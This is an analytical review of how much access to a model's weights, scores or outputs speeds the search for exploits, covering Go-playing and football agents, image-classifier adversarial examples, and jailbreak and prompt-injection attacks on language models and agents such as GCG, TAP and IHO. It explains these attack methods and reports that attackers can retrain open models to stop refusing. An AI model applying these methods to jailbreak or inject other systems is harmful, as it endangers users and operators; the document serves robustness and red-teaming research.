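Copying a known exploit can take far less effort than finding it. After watching the passing adversary, Wang and colleagues wrote a few simple programs by hand. One played random legal moves near the edge of the board and, as white, won 45% of its games against KataGo without search, though it failed once KataGo searched even slightly. The cyclic exploit took much more skill to copy, but the Go expert on the team learned it from game records and beat the strongest KataGo bot on a public server in 14 games out of 15.

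### What KataGo's openness supplied

The attack needed so many games that, on a closed service allowing an attacker one 20-minute game at a time, the passing adversary would need about three and a half years of play and the cyclic adversary 38 years. An attacker could shorten this by opening many accounts, but the service's owner could easily notice thousands of simultaneous games with the same odd style.

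The attack also required more than playing games against KataGo. The adversary examined 600 positions before each move, and many of these steps required a reply from KataGo's network in a position that never arose in the game. If the adversary made 100 moves per game and 100 such requests per move, a million games would involve ten billion requests, none of which would be answered by a service that only lets people play complete games.

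Whether the attacker can read KataGo's move probabilities matters less. The search uses them only to draw a reply, so a program that returned one move drawn at random from them for any position would also work. Reading the probabilities is more convenient, because the attacker can store them and draw again without another request. The search doesn't use KataGo's estimate of who is winning. A private copy that shows only its moves could therefore support nearly the same attack, as long as its owner can set up any position and the copy draws its replies from its network's probabilities.

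The published training history supplied the curriculum of weaker opponents. Developers who release only a finished network don't provide these opponents, though an attacker can still weaken a finished Go program by limiting its search. The early networks were useful mainly as training partners, since the tricks that beat them often failed against later ones. About 220 million steps into its training, the cyclic adversary was beating KataGo when it played without search, by capturing large groups with few empty points around them. The adversary switched to capturing circular groups at around 270 million steps, but still struggled against KataGo with search until nearly 500 million.

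KataGo's weights played only a small part in the search for exploits. In one side experiment, Wang and colleagues started an adversary from the weights of an early KataGo network. It found a weakness in the new rule against passing, which forces KataGo to play in positions where any move is a mistake, but it lost to the normal version of KataGo. After they had found the exploit, they also tried to explain why it worked by comparing KataGo's activations in nearly identical positions, only one of which contained a loop. A few groups of units in the network's 26th layer responded very differently.

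The weights could reduce the training needed for one part of the attack. Running KataGo's whole search inside the adversary's search predicts KataGo's moves accurately but takes a lot of computation, so Wang and colleagues propose training a separate network to predict those moves in games against the adversary. An attacker who has KataGo's weights can start this network from a copy of them and adjust it. Without the weights, the network would have to start from random values and learn KataGo's play from observation. Wang and colleagues cite an attack in other games that used tens of millions of time steps to learn to imitate its victims, and they expect that Go would take even more. The weights would therefore save the attacker many games, though they do not estimate how many.

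Gradients had no obvious use here, because an adversary can change KataGo's input only by playing legal moves, and the effect of a move depends on dozens of later ones. Gradients are more useful to someone who can alter what an agent sees. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such attacks on agents including ones that play Atari games and football. Some of the data for the attack comes from a method that follows the victim's gradients, with three substitute agents taking the victim's place when its policy is unavailable. But an opponent in a game can't normally edit the other player's view. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a driver who can change what a self-driving car's camera sees only by doing something physically possible.

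### A similar attack on a closed program

Timbers and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, independently developed a very similar method and used it on a proprietary copy of AlphaZero, the company's program for Go, chess and shogi. Outsiders could not download this copy, but the researchers could run it as often as they wanted. Like the KataGo adversary, their adversary queried AlphaZero's policy whenever its search reached AlphaZero's turn.

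According to Wang and colleagues, this adversary won 90% of its Go games against AlphaZero without search and 65% when AlphaZero examined 800 positions per move. They estimate that AlphaZero's strength with that much search was between that of a top-300 professional and slightly above that of any human. Their own results are against a stronger opponent, KataGo, but the two attacks together are good evidence that KataGo was not uniquely fragile. The attacks also show that this kind of exploit search depends on running the victim, which a company's own staff can do without releasing it.

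Timbers and colleagues trained their adversary for 100,000 learning steps, an eighth of the usual 800,000 for AlphaZero. Each experiment used about 132 of Google's specialised AI chips. Learning steps do not measure the computation needed to play the games, so this fraction is not directly comparable with the figure for the cyclic adversary, which used 14% as much computation as KataGo.

An attacker with less access, who sees only the opponent's moves, can train a network to imitate the opponent or estimate its move probabilities by asking for a move in the same position many times. Estimating a probability of 50% to within about ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 100 requests. These estimates matter most in games with hidden information, such as poker, where the search uses the opponent's probabilities to work out which cards the opponent probably holds. A poor imitation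 makes the adversary weaker, but any win against the real opponent still proves that the opponent is exploitable.

### Adversaries that watch the victim's activations

Comparing the resources these attacks used does not show how much faster an attacker becomes with more access. The adversaries that took the fewest resources had the least access, but they also faced the weakest victims. A useful comparison has to keep the victim the same and change only what the attacker can see.

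Casper, Killian and colleagues first trained 20 victim agents in Google Research Football, a simulated game in which each agent controls a team of 11 players. Each victim trained for 50 million time steps. For the first half, the victims played a simple rule-based opponent and received a reward for varying their actions. For the second half, they played another agent from the first half and received a penalty for varying their actions, which made their play more predictable.

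The researchers then trained adversaries against each victim for another 50 million steps. An adversary earned 1 point for scoring a goal, lost 1 for conceding one, and gained 0.1 for each tenth of the pitch that it moved the ball forward. Every adversary could see the pitch, and they differed only in what they saw of the victim's internal state at each step. Casper, Killian and colleagues call all three better-informed types white-box, but one of them saw only the victim's outputs, which most other schemes would call gray-box access.

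| What the adversary saw besides the pitch | Level of access | *p* value against the black-box control |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Black-box | |
| Probabilities of the victim's next actions, and its estimate of how the game was going | Gray-box | 0.00638 |
| Activations in the last layer of the victim's network | White-box | 0.00001 |
| All of these | White-box | 0.00002 |

All three better-informed types learned faster than the control and ended up playing better against the victims. The two that saw activations did best, and both scored as well after 5 million steps as the control did after 50 million. Each *p* value is the probability of seeing an advantage at least that large if the extra information made no difference. Even the largest is convincing after allowing for three comparisons.

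The adversaries with white-box access received the victim's activations as additional observations, but they did not use gradients either. The victim has to compute these activations anyway to choose an action, so someone who already runs a copy can read them with almost no extra computation. The control could play just as many games against its own copy of the victim, which makes the experiment an unusually clean test of whether seeing the activations helps.

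### How far the tenfold figure generalises

The *p* values support the claim that seeing activations helped against victims of this kind. They are not a test of the factor of ten, which comes from comparing points on two learning curves. Such ratios can be misleading when learning has almost levelled off. For example, the cyclic adversary's win rate against KataGo rose by less than two percentage points while its training compute nearly doubled, so a faster method's speed-up over it would be very different at a 94% win rate than at 95.7%. Similarly, if the football control had improved little in its last 20 million steps, its result could support a speed-up of six almost as well as one of ten.

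The extra information may also have improved the adversaries' play without helping them find a weakness sooner. During every game, they saw the victim's internal state, which in two of the three cases included its likely next action. Casper, Killian and colleagues intended this to give the adversaries information about the near future. Such information can help an adversary win even if the victim has no particular flaw, and the experiment does not separate this advantage from faster learning. To play the same way against someone else's agent, the adversary would need a copy of that agent running during the match on the same observations. An attacker could do that with an open-weight agent, but would have to rely on a surrogate if the agent were closed.

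It is unclear whether the adversaries found exploits in the sense that Wang and colleagues have in mind. Casper, Killian and colleagues count any agent that is good at making the victim fail as an adversary. Their victims had trained for 50 million steps, compared with at least 680 million for the robots that Gleave and colleagues attacked, and the control had trained as much as its victim. Some of the adversaries may simply have become better at football. Matches against a third agent, in the same role as the amateur who beat the KataGo adversary, would help show whether they had.

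The effect could be larger or smaller with stronger victims. Weaknesses are harder to find by chance in a strong agent, so examining its activations might save more time. Gleave and colleagues found that their adversaries produced unusual activations in their victims, and KataGo's network responded differently to circular groups. An attacker who looked for positions with unusual activations might have noticed those groups much earlier.

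However, some internal information can mislead an attacker about the weakness it is looking for. Casper, Killian and colleagues gave some adversaries the victim's estimate of how the game was going because, when one side must lose, what is bad for the victim is good for the adversary. But during the cyclic attack, KataGo's estimate was wrong for most of the game. An adversary relying on that estimate would have treated itself as losing badly and avoided the positions in which it was about to win. The KataGo adversary learned its own estimates from the results of games, and these changed more slowly and were less confident than KataGo's. In the football experiment, adversaries that saw only activations did about as well as those that also saw the victim's estimate, so the speed-up there probably didn't depend on the estimate.

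The same researchers found a smaller advantage with a related method on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They trained 18 adversaries to make the model produce toxic text, and nine of them could see its activations. All 18 could alter the activations, so the experiment tested a form of tampering rather than exploits of the unmodified model. The adversaries that could see the activations were ahead after 90,000 steps (*p* = 0.00193), but the two groups performed similarly after 150,000. Casper, Killian and colleagues call the improvement modest, and note that an attacker may still need a great many steps even with a tenfold speed-up in a game.

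Dividing the cyclic adversary's 2,223 GPU-days by ten would therefore be the wrong way to estimate how much compute an attacker with access to KataGo's activations would need. The football control had no information about its victim beyond what happened on the pitch, while the KataGo adversary could already query how its victim would reply in any position. Some of the tenfold gain may come from information that the KataGo attack was already using. The relevant comparison for KataGo is between an adversary that can query its network and one that can also see inside it. In the football experiment, that gap was smaller than the gap between the adversary that saw activations and the control.

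## How fast exploits are found in image classifiers

Gradients were of little use to the attackers of game agents, because they could change what the victim saw only by making legal moves. An image classifier is a program that gives a picture a label, such as "tiger cat" or "bus". Its attacker can often change every pixel of the picture slightly. An adversarial example is a picture changed in a way that people barely notice but that makes the classifier give the wrong label. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular one, which is harder.

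Researchers limit how far an attack may change each colour value in a picture. If the values run from 0 to 1, a common limit is 8/255, or about 0.03. Most attacks need a new search for every picture, whereas the attack on KataGo needed a large amount of computation once and could then win repeatedly.

Newer systems, such as language models that accept pictures, have the same weakness. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) explain in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* that these models inherit the flaws of the image networks they use to process pictures. Of the 65 studies their survey tabulates, 58 involve images or video.

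### Following the gradient

A classifier's loss is a number that rises as the classifier gets worse at giving the correct label. The gradient of the loss shows which direction of change in each value of the picture raises the loss. Changing one value makes almost no difference, but a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Suppose that all the values matter equally and that each changes by the same small amount. If every value changes in the direction that raises the loss, the combined effect is 150,528 times that of changing one value. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel out, and the total is typically only about √150,528, or 388, times that of changing one value. Using the gradient therefore makes the effect about 388 times as large as that of a typical random change of the same size.

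The standard attack that uses this is projected gradient descent. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) gives its update as

*x*ᵗ⁺¹ = Π(*x*ᵗ + α · sign(∇*J*(θ, *x*ᵗ, *y*)))

Here *x*ᵗ is the picture after *t* steps, *y* is the correct label, θ is the classifier's weights, *J* is the loss, and ∇*J* is its gradient with respect to the picture. The sign function reduces each value of the gradient to its direction, +1 or −1, and α is the step size. Π is the projection, which moves any value beyond the limit back to it. With brightness levels from 0 to 255, a limit of 8 and a step of 2, a value that starts at 100 and always gets a positive sign goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108, and then stays at 108. A targeted attack uses the loss for the attacker's chosen label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

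An attacker who has the weights can compute the whole gradient with one forward pass (an ordinary run of the network) and one backward pass. Without the weights, an attacker can estimate the gradient from the network's scores by changing one value at a time, which takes 150,529 queries, one for the original picture and one for each of its 150,528 values. An attack of 20 steps therefore needs 20 forward and 20 backward passes with the weights, or about three million queries with this method of estimation.

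Prices and rate limits made it hard to send three million queries to a commercial service. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, report that the image service Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries, so an attack on a single picture would have cost about $7,200. Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute, according to Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*. At that rate the attack would have taken about 28 hours.

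### Cheaper attacks that read the scores

Attackers without the weights rarely need an exact gradient. Ilyas and colleagues estimated it from random directions. They added a faint pattern of random noise to the picture, subtracted the same pattern from a second copy, and compared the probabilities that the classifier gave to the target label. After doing this with *m* patterns, they computed

*g* = (1 / 2*m*σ) · Σ [*P*(*x* + σ*u*ᵢ) − *P*(*x* − σ*u*ᵢ)] · *u*ᵢ

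where *uᵢ* is a noise pattern, σ is its strength and *P* is the probability of the target label. Patterns that raise the probability pull the estimate *g* towards themselves, and patterns that lower it push the estimate away. Each pattern costs two queries however many pixels the picture has. The estimate is rough, but projected gradient descent uses only its signs and corrects itself over many steps.

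Ilyas and colleagues tried this on 1,000 pictures from ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 possible labels. They allowed each value to change by up to 0.05 and chose the target labels at random. The attack succeeded on 99.2% of the pictures with a median of 11,550 queries, less than a tenth of the number needed to estimate a single gradient by changing one value at a time. They also ran a targeted attack on Google's commercial service, which shows scores for only some of the labels.

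*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses no gradients. It first adds coloured vertical stripes, one pixel wide, to the picture. It then repeatedly picks a random square, changes its colours as far as the limit allows, and keeps the change if it narrows the gap between the correct label's score and the highest other score. The squares shrink as the search goes on. With the same limit of 0.05, the attack failed on at most 0.3% of pictures for each of three ImageNet classifiers, and the average number of queries ranged from 31 to 197. On one classifier the median was a single query, because the stripes alone were usually enough to cause a misclassification.

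These figures show that general knowledge about image networks can replace some of the information in the weights. They are for untargeted attacks, so they do not show that random squares are a hundred times better than estimated gradients. Most image networks apply small square filters across the picture, and a square patch disturbs these filters more than scattered pixels do. When Andriushchenko and colleagues changed the same number of pixels in scattered positions, the average number of queries on one classifier rose from 73 to 339.

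### Attacks that see only the label

Many services show no scores. Papers on image attacks usually call an attack black-box whether or not the attacker sees scores, but *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) calls attacks with scores "soft-label" and attacks without them "hard-label". A label carries much less information than a score. It changes only when the image crosses the boundary between two labels, so the attacker has to search close to that boundary, as *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) explains.

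Ilyas and colleagues estimated the missing score by adding random noise to a picture many times and counting how often the classifier still returned the target label. Each estimate takes many queries, and the median attack took 2.7 million, over 230 times as many as when scores were available.

To disguise a picture, the Boundary Attack described in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) starts from another picture that the classifier labels differently, such as pure noise or a photograph of the target object. It takes a random step sideways, then a small step towards the original picture, and keeps the result only if the label is still wrong. After many steps, the result looks to people like the original.

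The Boundary Attack gets little information from failed steps, but HopSkipJump, by Chen and colleagues, uses both failed and successful ones. At a point on the boundary, it tests a batch of small random changes, adds up those that keep the wrong label and subtracts those that do not. The result points roughly along the gradient. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures with ten labels, about 70% of untargeted HopSkipJump attacks came within the limit of 8/255 after 1,000 queries. The Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to reach the same rate.

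Targeted attacks on ImageNet remained hard for HopSkipJump. After 20,000 queries, its median attack had to change at least one pixel value by 0.091, while an earlier attack that used gradients needed a change of only about 0.01.

Newer methods have improved on these results, though more for some kinds of picture than others. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) starts from a photograph with the target label. It rotates, crops or recolours the photograph, or adds noise, and records whether each value is higher or lower than in the picture under attack. This gives a direction, which the method tests with one query and refines only if it reaches the target label. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 0.03 and 5,000 queries, the targeted success rate was 81.0%, compared with 51.8% for HopSkipJump. On ImageNet it was 40.2%, compared with 35.5%, even though the limit there was 0.2, large enough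 for the changes to be visible. Giving the attacker 30 photographs of the target instead of one raised the ImageNet figure to 77.4%.

The table sets out the ImageNet results. The studies used different classifiers, so only large differences mean much.

| Attack | What the attacker sees | Goal | Limit on change | Success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues | All scores | Targeted | 0.05 | 99.2% | 11,550 (median) |
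| Ilyas and colleagues | Top label and its score | Targeted | 0.05 | 93.6% | 49,624 (median) |
| Ilyas and colleagues | Top label | Targeted | 0.05 | 90% | 2.7 million (median) |
| Square Attack | All scores | Untargeted | 0.05 | 99.7% to 100% | 31 to 197 (average) |
| GuidedRay, one photograph | Top label | Targeted | 0.2 | 40.2% | 5,000 (maximum) |
| GuidedRay, 30 photographs | Top label | Targeted | 0.2 | 77.4% | 5,000 (maximum) |

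The number of queries also affects an attacker's risk of being noticed. Label-only attacks often need up to tens of thousands of very similar queries, according to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026), and a service that stores earlier queries can look for that pattern.

### When gradients mislead

More access does not always produce a better attack, because some defences make a classifier's gradients useless while leaving it as fragile as before. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways this happens. The defence may include a step that has no useful derivative, change the picture at random before classifying it, or repeat so many computations that the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control.

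Thermometer encoding is a step with no useful derivative. It replaces each value in the picture with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Changing 0.66 to 0.67 doesn't change the row, so the gradient is zero. The designers combined this encoding with adversarial training, which trains a classifier to label adversarial examples correctly. They reported 80% accuracy under a white-box attack on CIFAR-10, but adversarial examples made using another model cut the accuracy to 67%.

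Athalye and colleagues treat it as a warning sign when white-box attacks do worse than black-box attacks. An attacker with the weights can also run any black-box attack, so white-box access cannot make an attacker weaker, and the researchers have probably chosen a bad white-box attack. To attack thermometer encoding, Athalye and colleagues ran it as normal but replaced its steps with a smooth slope when they computed the gradient. Accuracy fell to 30%, lower than with adversarial training alone.

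"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, whose designers all claimed they could withstand white-box attacks. Seven of the defences relied on misleading gradients. White-box attacks modified to work around those gradients completely defeated six of the seven and partly defeated the other.

Gradient-free search can save an attacker this repair work. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested a classifier of handwritten digits known to have misleading gradients. Under one limit on the size of the change to each picture, projected gradient descent with 100 fresh starts cut its accuracy to 36.0%. A single run of Square Attack, which doesn't use the weights, cut it to 2.4% with at most 10,000 queries per picture. Against another defence for digits, the gradient attack needed up to 10,000 fresh starts to cut accuracy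 to 4.1%, while one run of Square Attack cut it to 6.1%. Square Attack needed less computation in both cases.

### AI agents that break defences

Repairing a gradient takes expertise, which AI agents may be able to supply. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a language-model agent can break published image defences without help. The agent gets the defence's code, a working copy of the classifier and 1,000 pictures, and has to return altered pictures within the usual limits. The benchmark has 51 defences with their original research code and 24 that experts had rewritten as clear exercises for students. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy falls by more than half.

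The agent works in four stages. In the first version of the benchmark, from March 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 research defences to run in the required form. It made 22 of them differentiable, meaning that it could compute a gradient through the whole defence. It then found a useful single step for 13 and a full attack for 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of the TensorFlow software library, because the models kept calling functions that this version does not have.

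Scores rose within months. In the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, the best combination of agents broke 37% of the research defences and 87% of the exercises. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% and 79%. Its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the research defences. Models have become much better at programming since 2025, so these scores probably understate what agents can do now. Agents can also invent attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), they devised white-box algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones, though the targets were language models.

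The benchmark does not compare agents that have the weights with agents that lack them, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that gradient-free search would break many of the defences. Their results do show, however, that much of the difficulty of a white-box attack lies in ordinary programming. In their first experiments, running the model cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, a tiny fraction of an expert's wages. As agents improve, more people who download a model will be able to use its gradients.

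### What weights change for image attacks

If a classifier shows exact scores, an attacker without its weights can still copy any gradient attack step by step, by estimating each gradient one value at a time. Having the weights can therefore change only how long the attack takes. A service can prevent this estimation by rounding its scores, which hides the effect of tiny changes to the image, or by showing only labels.

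An attacker who sees only a classifier's labels can often still find exploits, given enough queries. Brendel and colleagues compared their label-only Boundary Attack with two gradient attacks on the same ImageNet classifier. Its changes to the pictures were slightly larger than those of DeepFool, a fast gradient attack, and smaller than those of the more elaborate Carlini-Wagner attack. DeepFool needed about 44 forward and backward passes per picture, Carlini-Wagner about 32,000, and the Boundary Attack 1.2 million. Without the weights, the attack thus took about 27,000 times as many passes as DeepFool and about 38 times as many as Carlini-Wagner. Brendel and colleagues ran their attack until it stopped improving, but it needed far fewer steps to make changes that people could hardly see.

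Needing many queries is much less of a disadvantage for an attacker with a private copy of the classifier, even if its weights are hidden. On a graphics processor that classifies 1,000 pictures a second, 1.2 million queries take 20 minutes. Through a service that allows 1,800 requests a minute, they take 11 hours, and at Clarifai's 2018 price they would have cost nearly $2,900.

The evidence is weaker for adversarially trained classifiers. With 5,000 queries, GuidedRay succeeded on only 5.7% of pictures against one such classifier, and none of the older label-only methods exceeded 1.3%. Gradient attacks reduced a similar classifier to 47% accuracy in tests by Athalye and colleagues. However, those attacks were untargeted, while Yuan and colleagues ran only targeted attacks, which are harder, so this explains part of the gap. These figures don't show whether a few million queries would be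 enough for the remaining pictures. On handwritten digits, Andriushchenko and colleagues allowed Square Attack 50 runs of up to 20,000 queries each. It came within about a tenth of a percentage point of the best white-box result on one adversarially trained classifier and beat the best white-box result on another.

How much the need to query a classifier slows an attacker depends on the attacker's goal. Square Attack needed an average of 73 queries per image to get any wrong label from one ImageNet classifier. At 1,800 requests a minute, doing this for 1,000 images would take about 40 minutes. Ilyas and colleagues needed 2.7 million queries per image to get a chosen label when the classifier returned only labels. At the same request rate, doing that for 1,000 images would take nearly three years.

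## How fast exploits are found in language models and the agents built on them

With image models, an attacker who has the weights usually needs to run the model far fewer times to find an exploit than one who doesn't. Much of this advantage disappears with language models, and several of the strongest attacks on them use no gradients. An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as an email account. A prompt injection succeeds only if the agent takes a specific action, such as sending a particular message to a particular address.

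### Why gradients help less with text

A gradient predicts the effect of a very small change. Suppose that changing one input number by *h* changes an attacker's loss by −2*h* + 3*h*², where a lower loss is better for the attacker. The gradient at the starting point is −2. For a small change to a pixel, such as *h* = 0.03, the gradient predicts that the loss will fall by 0.06, and it falls by 0.0573. For a large change, *h* = 1, the gradient predicts a fall of 2, but the loss rises by 1.

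A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, and the gradient shows what would happen if those numbers changed slightly. But most lists close to the original do not correspond to any token, so the attacker has to substitute another token, whose numbers may be very different.

GCG uses the gradient only to shortlist swaps of one token for another. At each step, it tests 512 of these swaps and keeps the one with the lowest loss, which measures how unlikely the model is to give the attacker's chosen reply.

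Testing candidate token swaps is essential. Zou and colleagues tried to make Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model, produce 100 exact strings. Two older methods that treat the choice of tokens as continuous produced none. GCG, which uses the gradient to shortlist swaps and then tests them, produced 88. AutoPrompt also shortlists swaps this way and tests just as many, but it produced 25. The main difference is that AutoPrompt considers only one position in the attack string at each step, while GCG considers all of them.

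GCG usually takes 500 steps, during which it runs the model 256,000 times and computes 500 gradients. If each gradient takes as much computation as three ordinary runs, the gradients account for less than 1% of the total. The rest is ordinary runs, which require a copy of the model that returns token probabilities, but not access to its weights.

The gradient could still save a great deal of work by improving the shortlist, depending on how much better its suggested swaps are than random ones. An attacker without gradients could also test 512 swaps per step, choosing them at random. Testing all 640,000 possible swaps at every step would take 320 million runs, 1,250 times as many as GCG uses. Zou and colleagues compared GCG with three other methods, none of which chose swaps at random.

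### Random swaps and language models as attackers

Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) made this comparison in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. They used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces, banks, travel services and chat channels. In each simulation, an agent carries out a user's task while reading material that an attacker may have altered. A program then checks whether the agent did what the attacker wanted, for example by looking for a transfer in the simulated bank account.

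Hofer and colleagues attacked Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. On tasks from two of the four settings, GCG succeeded in about 25% of trials when it used gradients and in about 33% when it chose its swaps at random. The random version still needs the probability of the attacker's chosen reply, so it requires gray-box access. The researchers describe the two versions as comparable, and the result comes from one small model. Still, gradients, the main reason for needing the weights, gave the attacker no visible benefit.

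Hofer and colleagues also compared GCG with a black-box method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP). In TAP, one language model writes candidate injections, another scores the victim's responses, and the search continues from the highest-scoring candidates. With their settings, TAP tests at most about a hundred candidates, while GCG tests 800 × 256 = 204,800.

The attacks took two forms. A single-task attack targets one known combination of user task and attacker's goal. A universal attack has to work whatever the user asks the agent to do, which is closer to the situation of someone who plants text on a web page. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B across 80 task combinations.

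| Attack | Access to the victim | Single-task success | Universal success |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP, with GPT-5 writing the injections | Black-box | 44.6% | 45.2% |
| TAP, with GPT-5-mini writing the injections | Black-box | 36.6% | 10.7% |
| GCG | White-box | 23.0% | 24.1% |

With GPT-5, TAP was also faster than GCG. A single-task run took about 0.6 hours, compared with 1.5 for GCG, and a universal run took 2.4 hours, compared with 21.9. GCG's universal run took longer because it had to test its swaps on 18 training examples, for a total of about 3.7 million runs of the victim. These are wall-clock times and don't measure computation equally, since GPT-5 ran on OpenAI's servers.

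The black-box attack depended heavily on the model used to write it. With the weaker GPT-5-mini, universal TAP succeeded less than half as often as GCG. GCG also did at least as well as TAP in one of the four settings, the simulated workplace. The claim that black-box attacks beat white-box ones on this benchmark therefore applies to attackers who can use a strong language model. Hofer and colleagues did not give GCG comparable help from a language model.

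Attackers may struggle to get a model's help writing injections, because models with safety training sometimes refuse. When the researchers used GPT-5-mini as the attacker, nearly half of the final outputs from unsuccessful searches were refusals or empty answers. After they changed their set-up, the share fell to about a quarter. Open weights can help even an attacker who never examines the target's internals, because the attacker can download a capable model, retrain it not to refuse, and use it to write attacks on other systems.

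TAP was much less successful against GPT-5 itself, then one of the strongest closed models. Individual trials succeeded less than 5% of the time, but the universal version succeeded at least once in four attempts on 30% of the task combinations. Outsiders cannot compute GPT-5's gradients, so these results cannot be compared with a direct white-box attack.

### Twelve defences against four kinds of attack

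Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences, and their results provide much more evidence of what attackers can do without gradients. Three of the defences add instructions to the prompt, three retrain the model on examples of attacks, four use a separate detector, and two check for tampering using information the attacker is not supposed to know. In the original evaluations of most of these defences, attackers' success rates were near zero. Nasr and colleagues raised the rate above 90% for most of the twelve.

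The attacks came from GCG, reinforcement learning, a search program that uses a language model to vary the best prompts it has found, and a public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

RPO, which adds an optimised instruction to the prompt to stop the model from answering harmful requests, was the only defence tested against both a gradient attack and one of the alternatives. The gradient attack, GCG, succeeded in 96% of cases, and reinforcement learning succeeded in 98%. The reinforcement-learning attack was gray-box rather than purely black-box, because it learned from a score based partly on the victim model's token probabilities. The result suggests that an attacker with gray-box access could do about as well against this defence as one with gradients.

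The results for the other eleven defences can't settle the question, because Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to beat each one. They tested eight with the search program and human attackers, and three with only reinforcement learning. These choices show which methods experienced attackers prefer, but they also partly depended on what the researchers could access. One detector was proprietary, and some of the models behind the defences were closed, so the researchers could not have used gradients against them. A controlled test would run every attack against every defence with the same budget.

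Black-box attacks can succeed with few queries. Nasr and colleagues ran the search program against four models, each with no added defence and with seven different ones. Its success rate ranged from 47% to 100% across these 32 combinations. When it succeeded, the median number of queries to the victim was between 13 and 110, depending on the combination. These medians leave out cases in which the program found nothing within 800 queries, so they understate the effort needed against the harder systems. Each query also required a large language model to devise and assess the attempt. But even 800 queries are few enough to send through a paid service, whereas GCG's 256,000 would be much more expensive and conspicuous.

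Human attackers did even better when their results were pooled. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted, at least one person succeeded in every one, while the program succeeded in 69%. This compares one run of the program with up to several hundred people. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

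Most individual human attempts failed. With one defence in place, no more than 2.4% of submissions succeeded against any model. The competition therefore shows that a large group of motivated people can find exploits without weights, scores or gradients, but not that a typical person can do so quickly. Participants could also watch the agent's reasoning and tool use as it ran, which someone attacking a stranger's agent cannot do. That attacker could practise on their own account with the same service, if it showed them the same information.

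### The same number of attempts

In *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) compared jailbreaks more systematically. They allowed almost every attack 512 replies from the target model for each harmful request and used GCG as the white-box reference.

Indirect Harmfulness Optimization trains a language model to write jailbreaks. The model writes many prompts, the victim answers them, and an automated judge scores how harmful the answers are. Training then makes prompts like the highest-scoring ones more likely and those like the lowest-scoring ones less likely. After six rounds, the model can write prompts for new requests without further training. The method needs only the victim's replies. The model that writes the prompts is openly released, so this is another case in which the attacker's tool came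 from open weights.

The table shows the share of 60 requests on which each attack succeeded, according to the judge. The first three target models are ordinary open-weight models, and the other three were specially trained to resist jailbreaks.

| Victim | GCG (white-box) | Best older black-box attack | IHO (black-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 85% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85% | 92% | 87% |
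| Llama-3-8B | 53% | 73% | 73% |
| Llama-3-8B with Circuit Breakers | 0% | 32% | 62% |
| Llama-3-8B with latent adversarial training | 10% | 22% | 55% |
| Llama-2-7B with continuous adversarial training | 2% | 42% | 57% |

For every victim model, at least one older black-box attack did better than GCG. GCG was still fairly effective against the ordinary models, but it almost always failed against the specially trained ones.

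The budget of 512 replies covers only the attempts that count towards the final result. GCG also ran 500 steps of optimisation on each request. IHO's published settings call for 15,360 training replies in each of six rounds, or about 1,500 in total for each of the 60 requests. It could then attack 40 new requests without repeating this training, and it succeeded on 72% of them against Circuit Breakers, where GCG again succeeded on none. The comparison shows that black-box attacks can be more effective with the same number of final attempts, but not that they needed less computation.

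GCG's failures are also poor evidence that the weights are useless. Athalye and colleagues, writing about image classifiers, described it as a warning sign when a white-box attack does worse than a black-box one, and that happened here. GCG scored 0% against Circuit Breakers because GCG is weak, since IHO found working jailbreaks for most requests. A better method might use the same weights to find jailbreaks faster than IHO does.

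Limbach and colleagues had planned to test OpenAI's models, but OpenAI suspended their account during preliminary experiments, even though it had granted them research access for this kind of testing. They decided against attacking Anthropic's models for similar reasons. Their black-box method needed thousands of queries in training, and the owner of a closed service may stop an attacker before the training is finished, an obstacle that a private copy of the model removes.

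### How automated judges inflate success

Large experiments can produce hundreds of replies to each request, too many to read by hand, so researchers usually have another language model judge them. The judge's mistakes matter more when the attacker makes more attempts. If a judge wrongly counts 0.1% of harmless replies as successes, and its mistakes are independent, an attack that never works would appear to succeed on about 40% of requests after 512 attempts at each. With an error rate of 0.5%, it would appear to succeed on about 92%.

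Limbach and colleagues tested their judge by having one of the researchers read replies it had counted as successes, without knowing which attack or defence had produced them. The largest reported error was for an older attack on the model with Circuit Breakers. The success rate was 36.7% by the judge's count, a little over three times the human reader's 11.7%. This comparison covers one attack on one model and rests on one person's judgement of 65 replies.

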